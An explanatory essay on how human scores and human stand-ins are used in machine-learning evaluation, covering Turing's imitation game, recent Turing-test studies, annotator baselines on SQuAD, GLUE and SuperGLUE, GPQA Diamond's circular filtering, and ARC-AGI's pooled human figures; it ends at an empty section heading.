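# People in the model's role: human ceilings and human stand-ins in machine-learning evaluation

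## What a person in the machine's place can show

Researchers test a machine-learning system to find out what it can do. They call such a test an evaluation, or a benchmark when many groups use the same fixed set of questions. People nearly always write the questions or grade the answers. In some evaluations, a person also takes the model's place, answering the questions or arguing the case that a model would, and the researchers draw a conclusion about machines from how that person did.

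The most famous test in artificial intelligence starts with a person in the role that the machine later takes. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) described a game for three players. A man and a woman sit in one room. An interrogator in another room knows them only as X and Y, sends them typed questions, and has to work out which is which. The man tries to make the interrogator answer wrongly. The woman tries to help the interrogator, probably by telling the truth, though both players can claim to be the woman. Then a machine takes the man's part. Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with the question of whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often" in this version as in the game between the man and the woman.

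The man's rate of success is therefore the machine's standard. If men fool the interrogator in 30 games out of 100, a machine must do so in at least 30 to meet the standard. The man's performance sets this threshold, but the machine's answers do not have to resemble his. Sterrett (2000), in *Turing's two tests for intelligence*, considered this the chief merit of the man-woman game. Turing did assume that the machine's best strategy would be to answer as a man naturally would, but the scoring does not require it.

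Later accounts often replace the man's rate with a fixed number. Turing also forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, point out that this figure belongs to a separate prediction about machines around the year 2000. Turing's criterion sets no fixed number, so the man's rate has to be measured by running the game with people.

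Turing also imagined the reverse case, in which a man pretends to be the machine. The man would do badly because his slow, inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once, but nobody would conclude that he cannot think. Turing granted that a machine might likewise fail his game for reasons unrelated to whether it can think, and called this objection "a very strong one". He replied only that the objection need not trouble anyone if a machine does play the game well.

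### The game with language models

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran the version that most people now mean by "Turing test". The interrogator uses a split screen to chat by text with two "witnesses", a person and a program, for up to five minutes, then says which is the person. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 workers through Prolific, a website where researchers hire participants. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as witness. The human witnesses had to persuade the interrogator that they were human, and the experimenters gave them no character to play.

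The programs did get a character, in some conditions. All the language models received a short prompt which told them to convince the interrogator that they were human, and which also contained the human players' instructions, some recent news, and local knowledge such as the pay or the course timetable. A longer "persona" prompt added that the model should behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen also entered ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could catch a weak opponent. Over 1,023 games, interrogators picked the program as the human this often:

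| Program | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, short prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, short prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, short prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators had to choose between the two witnesses, so they picked the person over GPT-4.5 with its persona in only 27 percent of games. The result held, though less strongly, in 396 further games with 205 new Prolific workers and a longer limit of fifteen minutes per game. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then. Interrogators chose GPT-5 over the real person 59 percent of the time, Llama 56 percent and ELIZA 17 percent, but GPT-5's lead over an even split was only marginally significant.

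Jones and Bergen explain that interrogators compare each witness with their own ideas of how people and programs talk, because they cannot observe humanness directly. A program can therefore fit an interrogator's idea of a person better than a real person does. The reasons interrogators gave support this explanation. They cited linguistic style most often, and verdicts that judged a witness human for not knowing something were among the most accurate. Some interrogators judged ELIZA human because they did not expect an AI to be so rude.

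A program that nobody could tell from a person would win half its games. When a program won 73 percent, interrogators were in a sense telling the two apart but mislabeling them. Jones and Bergen acknowledge this reading and answer that real people presumably also differ in how human they seem, so a winning program is like a person who seems unusually human. That is plausible, but their games always matched a person with a program. Games between two people would show how much human witnesses vary in how human they seem.

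The people in this experiment also told the truth about themselves, which is the woman's part in Turing's game, not the man's. Turing's own comparison requires measuring how well human impostors do, and Wellyanto and colleagues did so in a game about particular individuals. In ten groups of three friends, one friend imitated another by text while the third tried to spot the real one. The impostors won 13 of 30 rounds, or 43 percent. A program built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro then imitated one of the paper's authors to 20 of his friends and colleagues, and won 7 of 20 rounds, or 35 percent. The program fell short by Turing's rule, but two more wins would have put it ahead. Neither rate differs detectably from 50 percent, so the study is better evidence that the comparison can be run than of its result.

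### Three uses for a human performer

In these games, people provide a human baseline, which is the score that a stated group of people reached on a test under stated conditions. This baseline can be surprisingly low. Wellyanto and colleagues report that in an older two-party version, where the interrogator meets a single witness and says "human" or "machine", people passed as human in only 66 percent of games. A program could therefore match people without convincing every interrogator. Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025) also used the two-party form in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*. Their interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54 percent of the time, which is about chance, but less often than they judged real people to be human.

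A person can also be a stand-in, playing a role in an evaluation meant for an AI system. Researchers do this when the system does not exist yet or is still too weak for the role, as when people argued in place of AI debaters. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) recounts that Turing first introduced a form of the imitation game in 1948, based on chess. Since no computer could yet run a chess program, a man worked out the program's moves by hand from written rules. *Turing's First Imitation Game* (2026) treats this version as one in which people approximate a machine, and argues that human and machine behaviour can become comparable under formal rules. The man was about as good as a stand-in can be, because the rules fixed every move and his own talent hardly mattered. Someone who plays a future AI debater has no such rules to follow, so the audience sees one person's idea of how a clever machine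 would argue, carried out with that person's ability.

Finally, a person in the model's role can produce training data. A demonstrator performs the model's task so that the model can learn to imitate the performance. For early chat assistants, people wrote both sides of conversations. The model can also learn the demonstrator's habits and errors.

One group of people can serve two of these purposes at once. After the rounds between friends, Wellyanto and colleagues interviewed the players about what had given people away: word choice, typing habits, and signs of diligence or sociability. They then wrote those signals into the program's prompt. This had a similar effect to training the model on the interviews, because the players who had set the reference score also told the builders how to reach it.

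### What a human score bounds

Call the best score among the people who took a test *h*, the best score that any person could reach *H*, and the best score that anything at all could reach *S*. Then

*h* ≤ *H* ≤ *S*

because the people tested are only some of the people there are, and people are only some of the things that could take the test. Suppose the best person scores 88 out of 100. Then 88 is attainable. If a model is stuck at 70, its makers cannot say that nobody could do better on those questions.

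The chain sets no upper limit. A model that scores 92 has beaten *h* but might still be below *H* if the testers never tested the most able people. The human score of 88 also does not rule out a later model scoring 99. People nevertheless often treat a human score as the highest that can be expected on a test and call it a human ceiling, whether or not this is justified. Justifying it requires showing that *S* is no higher than *h*. A perfect human score is enough to show this, since nobody can get more than 100 out of 100, but any lower score needs separate evidence.

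In the three-party game, a 50 percent win rate looked like a natural ceiling, because a program exactly like an ordinary person would win half its games against ordinary people. Jones and Bergen write that they know of nobody who had proposed requiring more than that to pass. GPT-4.5 won 73 percent of its games. The score rewarded seeming human to a stranger for five minutes, which the average person is not especially good at.

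Many human baselines are averages, so they fall below *h* and even further below any ceiling. Jones and Bergen took whoever signed up as human witnesses, but they chose the models and the persona prompt that had performed best in a preliminary trial of seven language models and five prompts. The 73 percent comes from new games played after that trial, so a lucky trial cannot have inflated it, but it is still a comparison between a selected program and unselected people.

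Even *h* needs care, because luck affects it. If twenty people each have an 80 percent chance of answering any one of 100 questions correctly, their scores will scatter around 80 with a standard deviation of 4 (the square root of 100 × 0.8 × 0.2), and the best of the twenty will score about 87 or 88 on average. That top scorer is no better than the others and would drop back to around 80 on a new set of questions. The effect grows with the number of people tested. Testers can get a safer *h* by giving the top scorers a second set of questions.

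### When the person is an attacker

The same inequality applies when the performer is trying to defeat something, such as an interrogator's judgement or a filter that blocks dangerous requests. The score is then how often the attacker succeeds, and a human attacker's rate is a lower bound on the best possible attacker's. If a human liar can defeat a procedure, a stronger AI system probably can too, because it could in principle type whatever the person typed.

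A person in the machine's place may succeed by using something the machine lacks. In Wellyanto and colleagues' study, one of the friends recognised the real author because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had held a bachelor party. The program received the same exchange but made no use of it. A human impostor who had been on that trip could have used the memory, but his success would be little evidence of what an AI system without access to it could do.

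If people standing in for a model try to lie and fail, we can conclude very little about whether a stronger AI would fail too. They may have been tired or unpractised, or may have given up after a few ideas when a machine would have tried thousands.

A Finnish experiment shows how this inference can mislead. Segersven and Henttonen (2026, *Cultural Competence in Context*) ran a three-party test in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2 and preregistered their prediction that the judges would spot it. They reasoned that the training data contains relatively little Finnish and that spoken Finnish differs a good deal from written Finnish. In earlier imitation games, second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in the country had also found it hard to pass as majority Finns, so they expected a program to struggle too. But 17 judges chose correctly, 16 chose wrongly and 3 were too unsure to count either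 way. Many judges had taken colloquial Finnish as the mark of a person, and the model could write it.

Thirty-six games are too few to rule out a modest ability among judges to detect the model, so "passed" is a weaker claim here than it sounds. But the human imitators' failure was plainly a poor predictor of how the machine would do.

### Circularity

A test is circular when its result follows from its instructions, selection filter or answer key rather than from what the performers did. We can't learn anything about the performers from such a result. Turing noticed a related problem. He explained digital computers by comparing them with a human computer, which in 1950 still meant a clerk who calculates by following fixed rules, and he remarked that using this comparison as a definition would risk "circularity of argument". If a digital computer is defined as something that can do the clerk's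 work, nobody can then discover that it does that work.

Instructions can produce the behavior a study is meant to measure. Suppose a team wants to know whether liars hesitate, and tells the lying group to think carefully before each reply. The liars answer more slowly than the truth-tellers, and the team reports that lying slows people down, although the instruction alone could explain the delay.

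Selecting test items according to how people or models did on them can have the same effect. For example, a company might write a thousand riddles and keep only the two hundred that its office staff solved and its chatbot got wrong. It could then report that the staff score 100 percent on the new test and the chatbot zero, but those scores result from how it chose the riddles.

People often write the answer key too, the list of answers that a test counts as correct. Suppose three radiologists label a set of X-rays, their majority vote becomes the key, and the same three then take the test. They score very well, while a program that finds a fracture all three missed loses a point.

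One way to check whether a result is circular is to ask whether the performers could have produced the opposite result by behaving differently. In the riddle example they couldn't, because the company had fixed both scores before it announced them. Real cases are usually less extreme, and a design can strongly influence a result without determining it. The persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's score by 37 points, a very large effect for instructions about slang and shyness. But the interrogators could still see through the act, and the undergraduates did so slightly more than half the time when Llama played the same role. Jones and Bergen's result therefore depends heavily on the instructions but isn't circular.

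### What has to match

Even a test that isn't circular can compare the wrong things. To draw conclusions about a machine from a person's result, evaluators should give both the same information, tools, time and incentive, and choose a person whose skill suits the claim.

Giving people and models the same information is hard. Jones and Bergen showed the models the human players' instructions, but the persona prompt added advice that no human witness received. They concede that people might have done as well as the models if told to play an introverted 19-year-old. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models could appear humanlike but were perhaps less able to work out how to do so. Segersven and Henttonen tried to remove the advantage by giving ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the game that the human players got and having it write its own role prompt.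 The model still passed, which suggests that newer systems need less coaching, at least in this game. But the experimenters also told it to roughly match the human respondent's word count, and no human player got a similar hint about the opponent.

Turing's man who poses as a machine fails because of his arithmetic. With a desk calculator he would do much better, though his mind would be the same. Conversely, a machine may have to hide its tools to pass as a person. In one of Turing's specimen exchanges, the witness is asked to add 34957 and 70764, waits about thirty seconds, and gives a total that is 100 too low.

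In Wellyanto and colleagues' study, the players had unequal time and different incentives. When the program faced the real author, he had to answer two chats at once, while a separate copy of the program handled each one. In ten other rounds, the program took the author's place and a human friend tried to imitate him; interrogators chose the program in seven. The friend received $10 whether or not he fooled anyone, whereas an impostor in the earlier all-human rounds earned $10 only for winning. The program's prompt stated no goal and never mentioned a rival or a way to win. There were too few rounds to tell which of these differences mattered.

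Results depend on the judges' skill as much as on the performers'. Llama with the persona prompt won 45 percent of its games against undergraduates and 65 percent against Prolific workers, a difference that comes entirely from who was playing. Jones and Bergen suspect that the students did better because they could ask each other about campus life. A human score therefore means almost nothing without a description of the people involved.

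A mismatch between the person's conditions and the machine's does less harm when it is clear which of them has the advantage. If a person with half the machine's time scores 88, then 88 is still attainable. Similarly, if a person lies their way past a filter without the tools an AI would have, their success is stronger evidence that the filter is weak. Failures by people at a disadvantage are misleading, because the machine might succeed where they did not. Stand-ins are the hardest to match because nobody has built the system they represent, so researchers have to guess how much information or skill to give them.

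Readers can only allow for such differences if they know about them. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, developers who use a human baseline should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, how long they had, and any important difference from the AI's version of the test. Common practice falls far short of this standard. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that read images as well as text. Of these, 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for participants.

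## Annotators as the human score on language benchmarks

In the language benchmarks of the late 2010s, "human performance" usually means the performance of annotators hired online, often for a few dollars an hour, to answer the test's questions. Similar annotators often wrote the answer key too. In those cases, the human score measures how well annotators agree with one another, which is not quite the same as how often people are right.

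SQuAD, a reading test from 2016, asks questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia, and each answer is a stretch of text in the paragraph. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) reviews how the makers of this and other tests arrived at their human scores. SQuAD's makers collected answers from at least three workers for each question, took one as the "human prediction" and marked it against the rest. For a second version in 2018, which added questions that the paragraph does not answer, they collected nearly five answers per question and chose the human prediction by majority vote.

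### Two annotators and a perfect machine

Suppose two annotators work through a long list of yes/no questions. Each is right 90 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, so that one person's error on a question makes the other's no more likely. They give the same answer when both are right and also when both are wrong, since there is only one wrong answer to give:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

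If the second annotator's answers serve as the key, the first scores 82 percent despite being right 90 percent of the time. A machine that is always right scores 90 percent, because it loses a point wherever the key is wrong. The leaderboard then shows the machine eight points above the human, and people may call it superhuman.

In this example, the modest claim that the machine makes fewer mistakes than a single annotator is true. The scoring also treats the two equally, since a machine that was right 90 percent of the time, with independent mistakes, would score 82 like the human. But 82 is not a human ceiling, because a person who made no mistakes would score 90 too.

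The comparison becomes misleading when the machine's mistakes are correlated with the key's. Suppose a machine is wrong on 10 questions out of 100, as often as the annotators, but five of its wrong answers match the key's. It loses points for its other five mistakes and for the five faulty questions it answered correctly, so it scores 90. A perfect machine would get the same score, yet this one is no more accurate than the human it appears to beat. A machine whose 10 mistakes all matched the key's would score 100.

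Such overlap is likely when developers train a model on thousands of examples labelled by the same sort of workers. The model can learn the workers' habits along with the task. On such a test, a "superhuman" model is one that predicts the answer key better than an additional annotator does, though it may not be better at reading.

### Five annotators and a vote

GLUE, released in 2018, averages scores on nine language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether one sentence follows from another. The best average rose from 70.0 at launch to 83.9 in May 2019, and Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, measured the remaining gap to human performance. They gave online workers brief instructions and 20 practice examples for each task, and excluded anyone who got fewer than 65 percent of them right. Five workers then answered each of up to 500 test questions per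 task, and for most tasks the majority answer counted as the human one. The human average was 87.1. BERT, a Google model that dominated the field that year, scored 80.5, and BigBird, a variant of BERT, scored 83.9.

A majority vote of five people is more accurate than one person. If each is right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 94 percent of the time. The GLUE method therefore tends to overstate human performance, whereas scoring a single annotator against others, as in the first SQuAD, tends to understate it.

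Voting doesn't help when all the annotators misunderstand the task in the same way. One GLUE task was to decide whether two questions from the website Quora were duplicates. After training on 20 labelled pairs, annotators agreed with the dataset's labels on 80.4 percent of pairs, compared with 89.3 percent for BERT, which had trained on 364,000. Nangia and Bowman also found it hard to write concise instructions that matched the labels, because they had no access to the material the dataset's makers used.

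They tested this in two ways. First, they kept only the questions on which all five workers agreed. The workers' score on the Quora task rose to 89.4 and BERT's to 92.5, while across all nine tasks people now led by 93.7 to 83.5. Part of the rise in the workers' score was bound to happen, because the filter uses the answers of the same people it scores, and five people who agree are more likely to be right than three who outvote two. For the second check, which avoids this problem, they trained BERT on only 500 Quora pairs, and its score fell to 75.4, below the workers'. Much of BERT's lead therefore came from the amount of labelled data, though a model with so few examples has also had less chance to learn the task.

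Nangia and Bowman called their human score a conservative estimate, and the grammar task supports this. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with the answer key, their workers scored 66.4, one point above BigBird. In an earlier study, the combined vote of linguistics PhD students had scored 71.3, about six points above BigBird.

*SuperGLUE* (2019), the successor to GLUE with ten harder tasks, measured human performance more carefully. For six of the tasks, it used newly hired workers, who checked each practice answer against the answer key. Only those who completed five practice assignments and scored at or above the median could go on to the real questions. This is a reasonable way to find capable people, and the models had also learned from the key, but the resulting baseline reflects the better half of a trained group. The human scores for the other four tasks came from earlier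 papers, each with its own method.

| Test | What counted as the human answer | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, first version | One worker's answer, marked against other workers' | $9 |
| SQuAD, second version | Majority vote of about five workers | $10.50 |
| GLUE | Majority vote of five workers on most tasks | $17 on average |
| SuperGLUE, six of ten tasks | Majority vote of five selected workers | $23.75 |

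None of these benchmarks measured the gap between models and people for long. Declerck and colleagues found that by 2023 the human baseline ranked 8th on the SuperGLUE leaderboard, 23rd on GLUE and 30th on SQuAD 2.0. Developers moved to harder tests because scores on these had little room left to improve.

### How far the "superhuman" scores hold up

On SuperGLUE, the best systems beat the human score on six of ten tasks. Declerck and colleagues argue that the comparison was unfair in several ways. One is that on seven of the tasks, people answered only part of the test that the models took. In BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, people answered 100 of the 3,245 questions and scored 89.0, while the best of the leading systems scored 92.4. But a score near 89 on 100 questions has a standard error of about 3 points (the square root of 0.89 × 0.11 / 100), so a different 100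 questions could easily have erased the lead.

The widest gap is on MultiRC, where a reader marks each of several candidate answers as true or false. People finished 7.8 points behind, and sampling can't explain the gap because they answered the whole test. Declerck and colleagues attribute it to errors in the answer key. One question asks what affects the motion of an object, and the key marks "Mass of the object" as true but "The object's mass" as false. Another asks how old an art collector was when he died, which the passage gives as 81. The key accepts "At the age of 81" and "80 years old" but rejects "81". BoolQ has similar faults. One of its passages calls shower gel a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the keyed answer is that it is bad to wash your hair with it.

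A careful reader loses points on SuperGLUE items with a wrong answer key, while a system that has learned patterns in the labels may not. Declerck and colleagues cite earlier work on tasks that ask whether one sentence follows from another. On several of those datasets, models that never saw the first sentence still scored higher than they would have by always giving the most common answer. Crowdworkers had tended to write false statements by adding a negation, and the models had learned to use negation as a cue. However, the faulty SuperGLUE items were hand-picked from tasks where the human score looked suspiciously low. They are evidence that the key has errors, but they can't be used to estimate the error rate or how much of the gap between human and system scores would remain if the key were corrected.

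The complaint about pay is more speculative. Workers on ReCoRD, a test that asks for a missing name in a news story, earned $3.60 an hour, and the MultiRC paper reports no rate. Declerck and colleagues suggest that low wages may have lowered the human scores, which is plausible, but nobody tested this by paying a second group more. Their objection to missing instructions is easier to accept. Many papers left out the guidelines, the training and even the number of annotators, so nobody can repeat the measurement.

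Declerck and colleagues also report that ChatGPT, tested without training on the benchmark's examples, scored 58.0 on COPA, a task about causes and effects on which people had scored 100 and the specialised systems about 99. The superhuman scores of that period came from systems that their developers had tuned to these particular tests. In the researchers' view, the evidence showed neither that the systems were ahead of people nor that people were ahead of the systems.

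### GPQA, where experts wrote the key

Harder tests need better-qualified people, both to write the answer key and to set the human score. GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues released in 2023, consists of four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Its full name includes "Google-proof", meaning that someone from outside the field should not be able to find the answer by searching the web.

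An expert wrote each question, and a second expert in the field tried to answer it and commented on it. The writer could then revise the question before a third expert tried it. Three skilled people from outside the field also tried it, with full use of the web, and there were bonuses for correct answers. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that the experts, who had or were working towards PhDs in the relevant subject, scored 65 percent. The outsiders scored 34 percent, after spending more than half an hour per question on average. Guessing would score 25 percent.

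The expert figure again comes from marking one person's answers against another person's key, so when an expert and a question writer disagree, either could be wrong. Rein and colleagues read the experts' comments and found that in about a quarter of the disagreements, the expert had described a mistake of their own. Counting those answers as correct raises the figure from 65 to 74 percent (65 plus a quarter of the remaining 35). The other 26 percent is some mix of faulty questions and mistakes the experts never noticed.

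Most developers now report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. For a question to be included, both experts had to answer it correctly, though Rein and colleagues also accepted questions that one expert got right if the other had made a clear, demonstrable mistake. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, no more than one of the three outsiders could have answered correctly.

So the scores of these same people on Diamond are largely fixed in advance. Once their admitted mistakes are set aside, the experts score 100 percent however much or little they know, and the outsiders cannot average more than 33.3 percent. If all three outsiders had guessed at every question, they would have averaged about 25 percent on the full collection. Removing every question that two or three of them got right would lower their average to about 17 percent, with no change in their knowledge. The gap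 between experts and outsiders on Diamond is therefore circular in the sense used here, at least for the people who validated the questions.

The remedy is to give the questions to experts and outsiders who had no part in choosing them. New experts would probably score above 65 percent, because the filter removes many faulty questions, but well below 100, because it also keeps some that the first experts got right by luck.

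Leaderboards tend to blur the difference between human scores on a full benchmark and human scores on a filtered subset. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* describes Diamond as the 198 questions on which experts achieve 65 percent and skilled non-experts 34 percent. Those scores come from the whole collection, before any filtering. The 34 percent can't be the non-experts' score on Diamond, because the filter limits that score to 33.3 percent.

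Diamond is still a reasonable test for models, because their answers played no part in selecting the questions, unlike in benchmarks whose makers keep a question only if a model fails it. The filter also improved the answer key, since more than one expert agreed on each answer. GPT-4 scored 39 percent when GPQA came out. By September 2026 the leading model on Vals AI's list had reached 95.45 percent, and Vals AI had stopped testing new models because the scores no longer separated them. Artificial Analysis reports 96.3 percent for GPT-6 Astra. These models very likely beat a typical expert's first attempt, but subtracting 65 from 96 does not give the size of their lead, because the two scores come from different sets of questions.

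A score of 96.3 percent means that about seven of the 198 questions were marked wrong, and the answer key may be at fault in some of them. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used many models' answers to search for suspect questions. In six of the 165 Diamond questions it covered, weaker models answered almost at random while stronger ones converged on an option that the key marks as wrong. The pattern of answers alone does not show whether the key is mistaken or the stronger models all fell for a wrong answer that the question writers designed to mislead non-experts.

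Some faulty questions can still be answered. One physics question in GPQA contains a wrong coefficient and misuses a technical term, but an expert can still find the keyed answer by ruling out the others. For models scoring near the top of the scale, part of the skill may be guessing what the question writer meant.

### What a sound baseline requires, and what it costs

*Position* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) makes recommendations for designing, carrying out and reporting human baselines, turns them into a checklist, and applies it to 115 baselines from evaluations of general-purpose models. According to its lay summary, most of the comparisons were not very trustworthy, and two faults were common: too few people, and tasks that looked the same for people and models but differed. BoolQ would be an example of the second fault, since people were scored on a hundred questions and models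 on 3,245.

Many reports also omit how many people they tested, at least for tests about images. In the audit behind *HumanVQA*, 28 of the 49 reports that gave a human score left this number out. *HumanVQA* then tested people on 960 of the questions under controlled conditions. Of 20 models, 13 beat people who saw each picture for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, but only 6 beat people who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked.

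They also failed to reproduce some published scores. For V\*, a test of small details in large pictures, the published human score was 98.95 percent, but their participants reached 60.6 percent at best. The participants could not zoom in, which may explain much of the difference.

The way researchers combine people's answers matters as much. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to justify summarizing human performance with anything other than the average or the measure they use for the model. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* shows why. Epoch AI gave eight teams of strong mathematics students and specialists 23 hard problems, four and a half hours and internet access. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best model on that test at the time, solved more problems than the average team but fewer than the eight teams combined, counting a problem as solved if any team solved it. Both comparisons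 are legitimate, but only the comparison with the average team would have supported a claim that the model was superhuman at mathematics.

Expert annotators may be too expensive for most benchmark makers. GPQA cost about $120,000 to produce, not counting Rein's salary, and its experts earned almost $100 an hour. People with the deepest knowledge tend to have good jobs already and little need for extra income. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* reports that the usual one, three or five raters per item are often too few. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* reports that reliable results took at least ten raters per item, although about 1,000 answers in total could be enough if the researchers divided them well between questions and raters.

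The strength of the objection depends on the test. A thousand answers at one minute each would cost $175 at the $10.50 an hour that SQuAD's workers earned. A thousand answers at 35 minutes each, roughly what GPQA's outsiders spent, would cost about $58,000 at $100 an hour. Cost is a poor excuse for omitting a human score from a reading test, but it is a real obstacle for graduate-level science, where a benchmark maker might reasonably omit one.

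Some repairs take little effort in either case. Researchers can score the models on the same hundred questions that people answered, and they can report how many people took part. *STREAM (ChemBio)* also allows a developer to leave out the human baseline if the report explains why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and offers another reference point, such as expert judgement or the scores of earlier models. Wei and colleagues argue for more rigour because policymakers and companies, as well as researchers, read these comparisons. Their argument applies most strongly to anyone claiming that a model has overtaken people. A developer who only wants to know whether this month's model is better than last month's has less need for a human score.

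Official guidance has begun to mention human baselines, though only briefly. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* set out advice for outside evaluators on behalf of nine countries and the European Union. It says that validated baselines such as human performance are beneficial when an evaluation compares AI with some alternative, and that they "should themselves be statistically robust". It gives the example of a model that scores 10 percent, which could be a strong or a poor result depending on how people do. The passage sets no minimum number of people or questions. A hundred questions would be plenty for judging that 10 percent, since an error of three points either way would hardly matter, but evaluators would need well over a thousand to support a claim that a model leads people by three points, as on BoolQ.

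## ARC-AGI: puzzles kept only if people solved them

ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks, uses members of the public to decide which puzzles to keep, much as GPQA used experts and outsiders to choose the questions in Diamond. Since the second benchmark, the series has included only puzzles solved by at least two of the people who tried them, and the human score is reported as 100 percent.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the first puzzles in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. He wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns something new, so every puzzle has its own rule and memorised answers don't help. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he founded with Mike Knoop, now runs the benchmarks and a yearly competition. "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, which the foundation defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a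 human can.

### What the human figures mean

Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but uses rules with several steps. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people need about 30 seconds for a typical ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds for one from ARC-AGI-2.

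ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. Each game has several levels. The first is easy and introduces the controls, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

| Benchmark | Human figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 98% | One person's score on 100 private puzzles |
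| ARC-AGI-2 | 100% | At least two of about nine testers solved each puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 100% | At least two of about ten testers finished each game |

The 98 percent is the share of puzzles a person got right. Two people tried all 100 private puzzles and got 97 and 98 right, and between them they solved every one. They were probably better than most people. When independent researchers gave ARC-AGI-1's public puzzles to 1,729 crowdworkers, the average score was 76 percent on the training puzzles and 64 percent on the harder evaluation puzzles. Yet for 99 percent of the evaluation puzzles, at least one of the ten or so workers assigned to the puzzle solved it.

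The 100 percent on ARC-AGI-2 is a pooled figure like that 99 percent, and no single person achieved it. Each of the 407 participants tried about 33 of the 1,848 test grids. A leaderboard that lists humans at 98 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 100 percent on ARC-AGI-2 makes the newer benchmark look slightly easier for people, although its puzzles take them about ten times as long.

A pooled figure gives a lower bound on *S*, the best score that anything could reach. If every puzzle was solved by at least one person, a system with all of those people's abilities could score 100. The figure does not establish *H*, the best score that any one person could reach.

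### The average participant on ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize's technical report for ARC-AGI-2 charts how many participants solved each puzzle. Based on that chart, the 120 puzzles in the semi-private evaluation set, which the foundation uses to test commercial models, had an average of about 4.8 solvers each. Nine or ten people tried a typical puzzle, so the average participant solved roughly half of the puzzles they tried (48 to 53 percent).

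The true figure may be a little lower, because a participant counted as having solved a puzzle after getting any one of its test grids right within two attempts, and about a third of the puzzles had more than one.

ARC Prize has published higher averages. The same technical report says that 75 percent of people solved a test grid they attempted, and the foundation's website has given 60 percent without clearly specifying the puzzles. The 75 percent probably reflects the large public training set, whose puzzles are easier. But those puzzles had about 6.4 solvers each, or 64 to 71 percent, so the training set doesn't fully explain the higher figure.

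Besides difficulty, the pay scheme and ambiguous puzzles could have lowered the average. Participants had 90 minutes and earned $5 per solved puzzle on top of a show-up fee of $115 to $150, so the best way to earn more was to abandon hard puzzles quickly. Some puzzles are also deliberately ambiguous, which is why ARC Prize allows two guesses. If most had several equally good answers, even a perfect solver might not get far above half. It now looks unlikely that most are this ambiguous, because Yi-Chia Chen's system scored 91.25 percent on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, according to EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026).

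### What a two-person filter lets through

Suppose only one person in nine can solve a certain puzzle, and nine people picked at random try it. The chances are:

- no solver: (8/9)⁹ ≈ 0.346
- exactly one solver: 9 × (1/9) × (8/9)⁸ ≈ 0.390
- two or more solvers: 1 − 0.346 − 0.390 ≈ 0.264

The puzzle has about a 26 percent chance of passing a filter meant to show that people can solve it. A puzzle that one person in five can solve passes 56 percent of the time, and one that half of people can solve almost always passes.

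The filter also makes the surviving puzzles look easier than they are. Puzzles that only one person in nine (11 percent) can solve had 2.3 solvers on average if they passed, which makes it look as if about a quarter of people can solve them. The filter has little effect on the figures for puzzles that most people can solve, so the average of 4.8 solvers is probably only slightly too high.

ARC-AGI-2's candidates included many hard puzzles, since more than 300 failed to get two solvers. If each person had a one-in-nine chance of solving any of those, about 110 other equally hard puzzles would have got two solvers and been kept. The real mix of difficulty is unknown, and some of the failed puzzles were presumably broken and unsolvable.

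The human figure of 100 percent is circular because ARC Prize kept only puzzles that people had solved. If the participants had been much worse at the puzzles, ARC Prize would have kept fewer puzzles, and the figure would still be 100 percent. The evidence about human ability is in the number of puzzles kept and the number of people who solved each one. As on GPQA Diamond, the models' scores don't have this problem.

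### The ARC-AGI-3 human study

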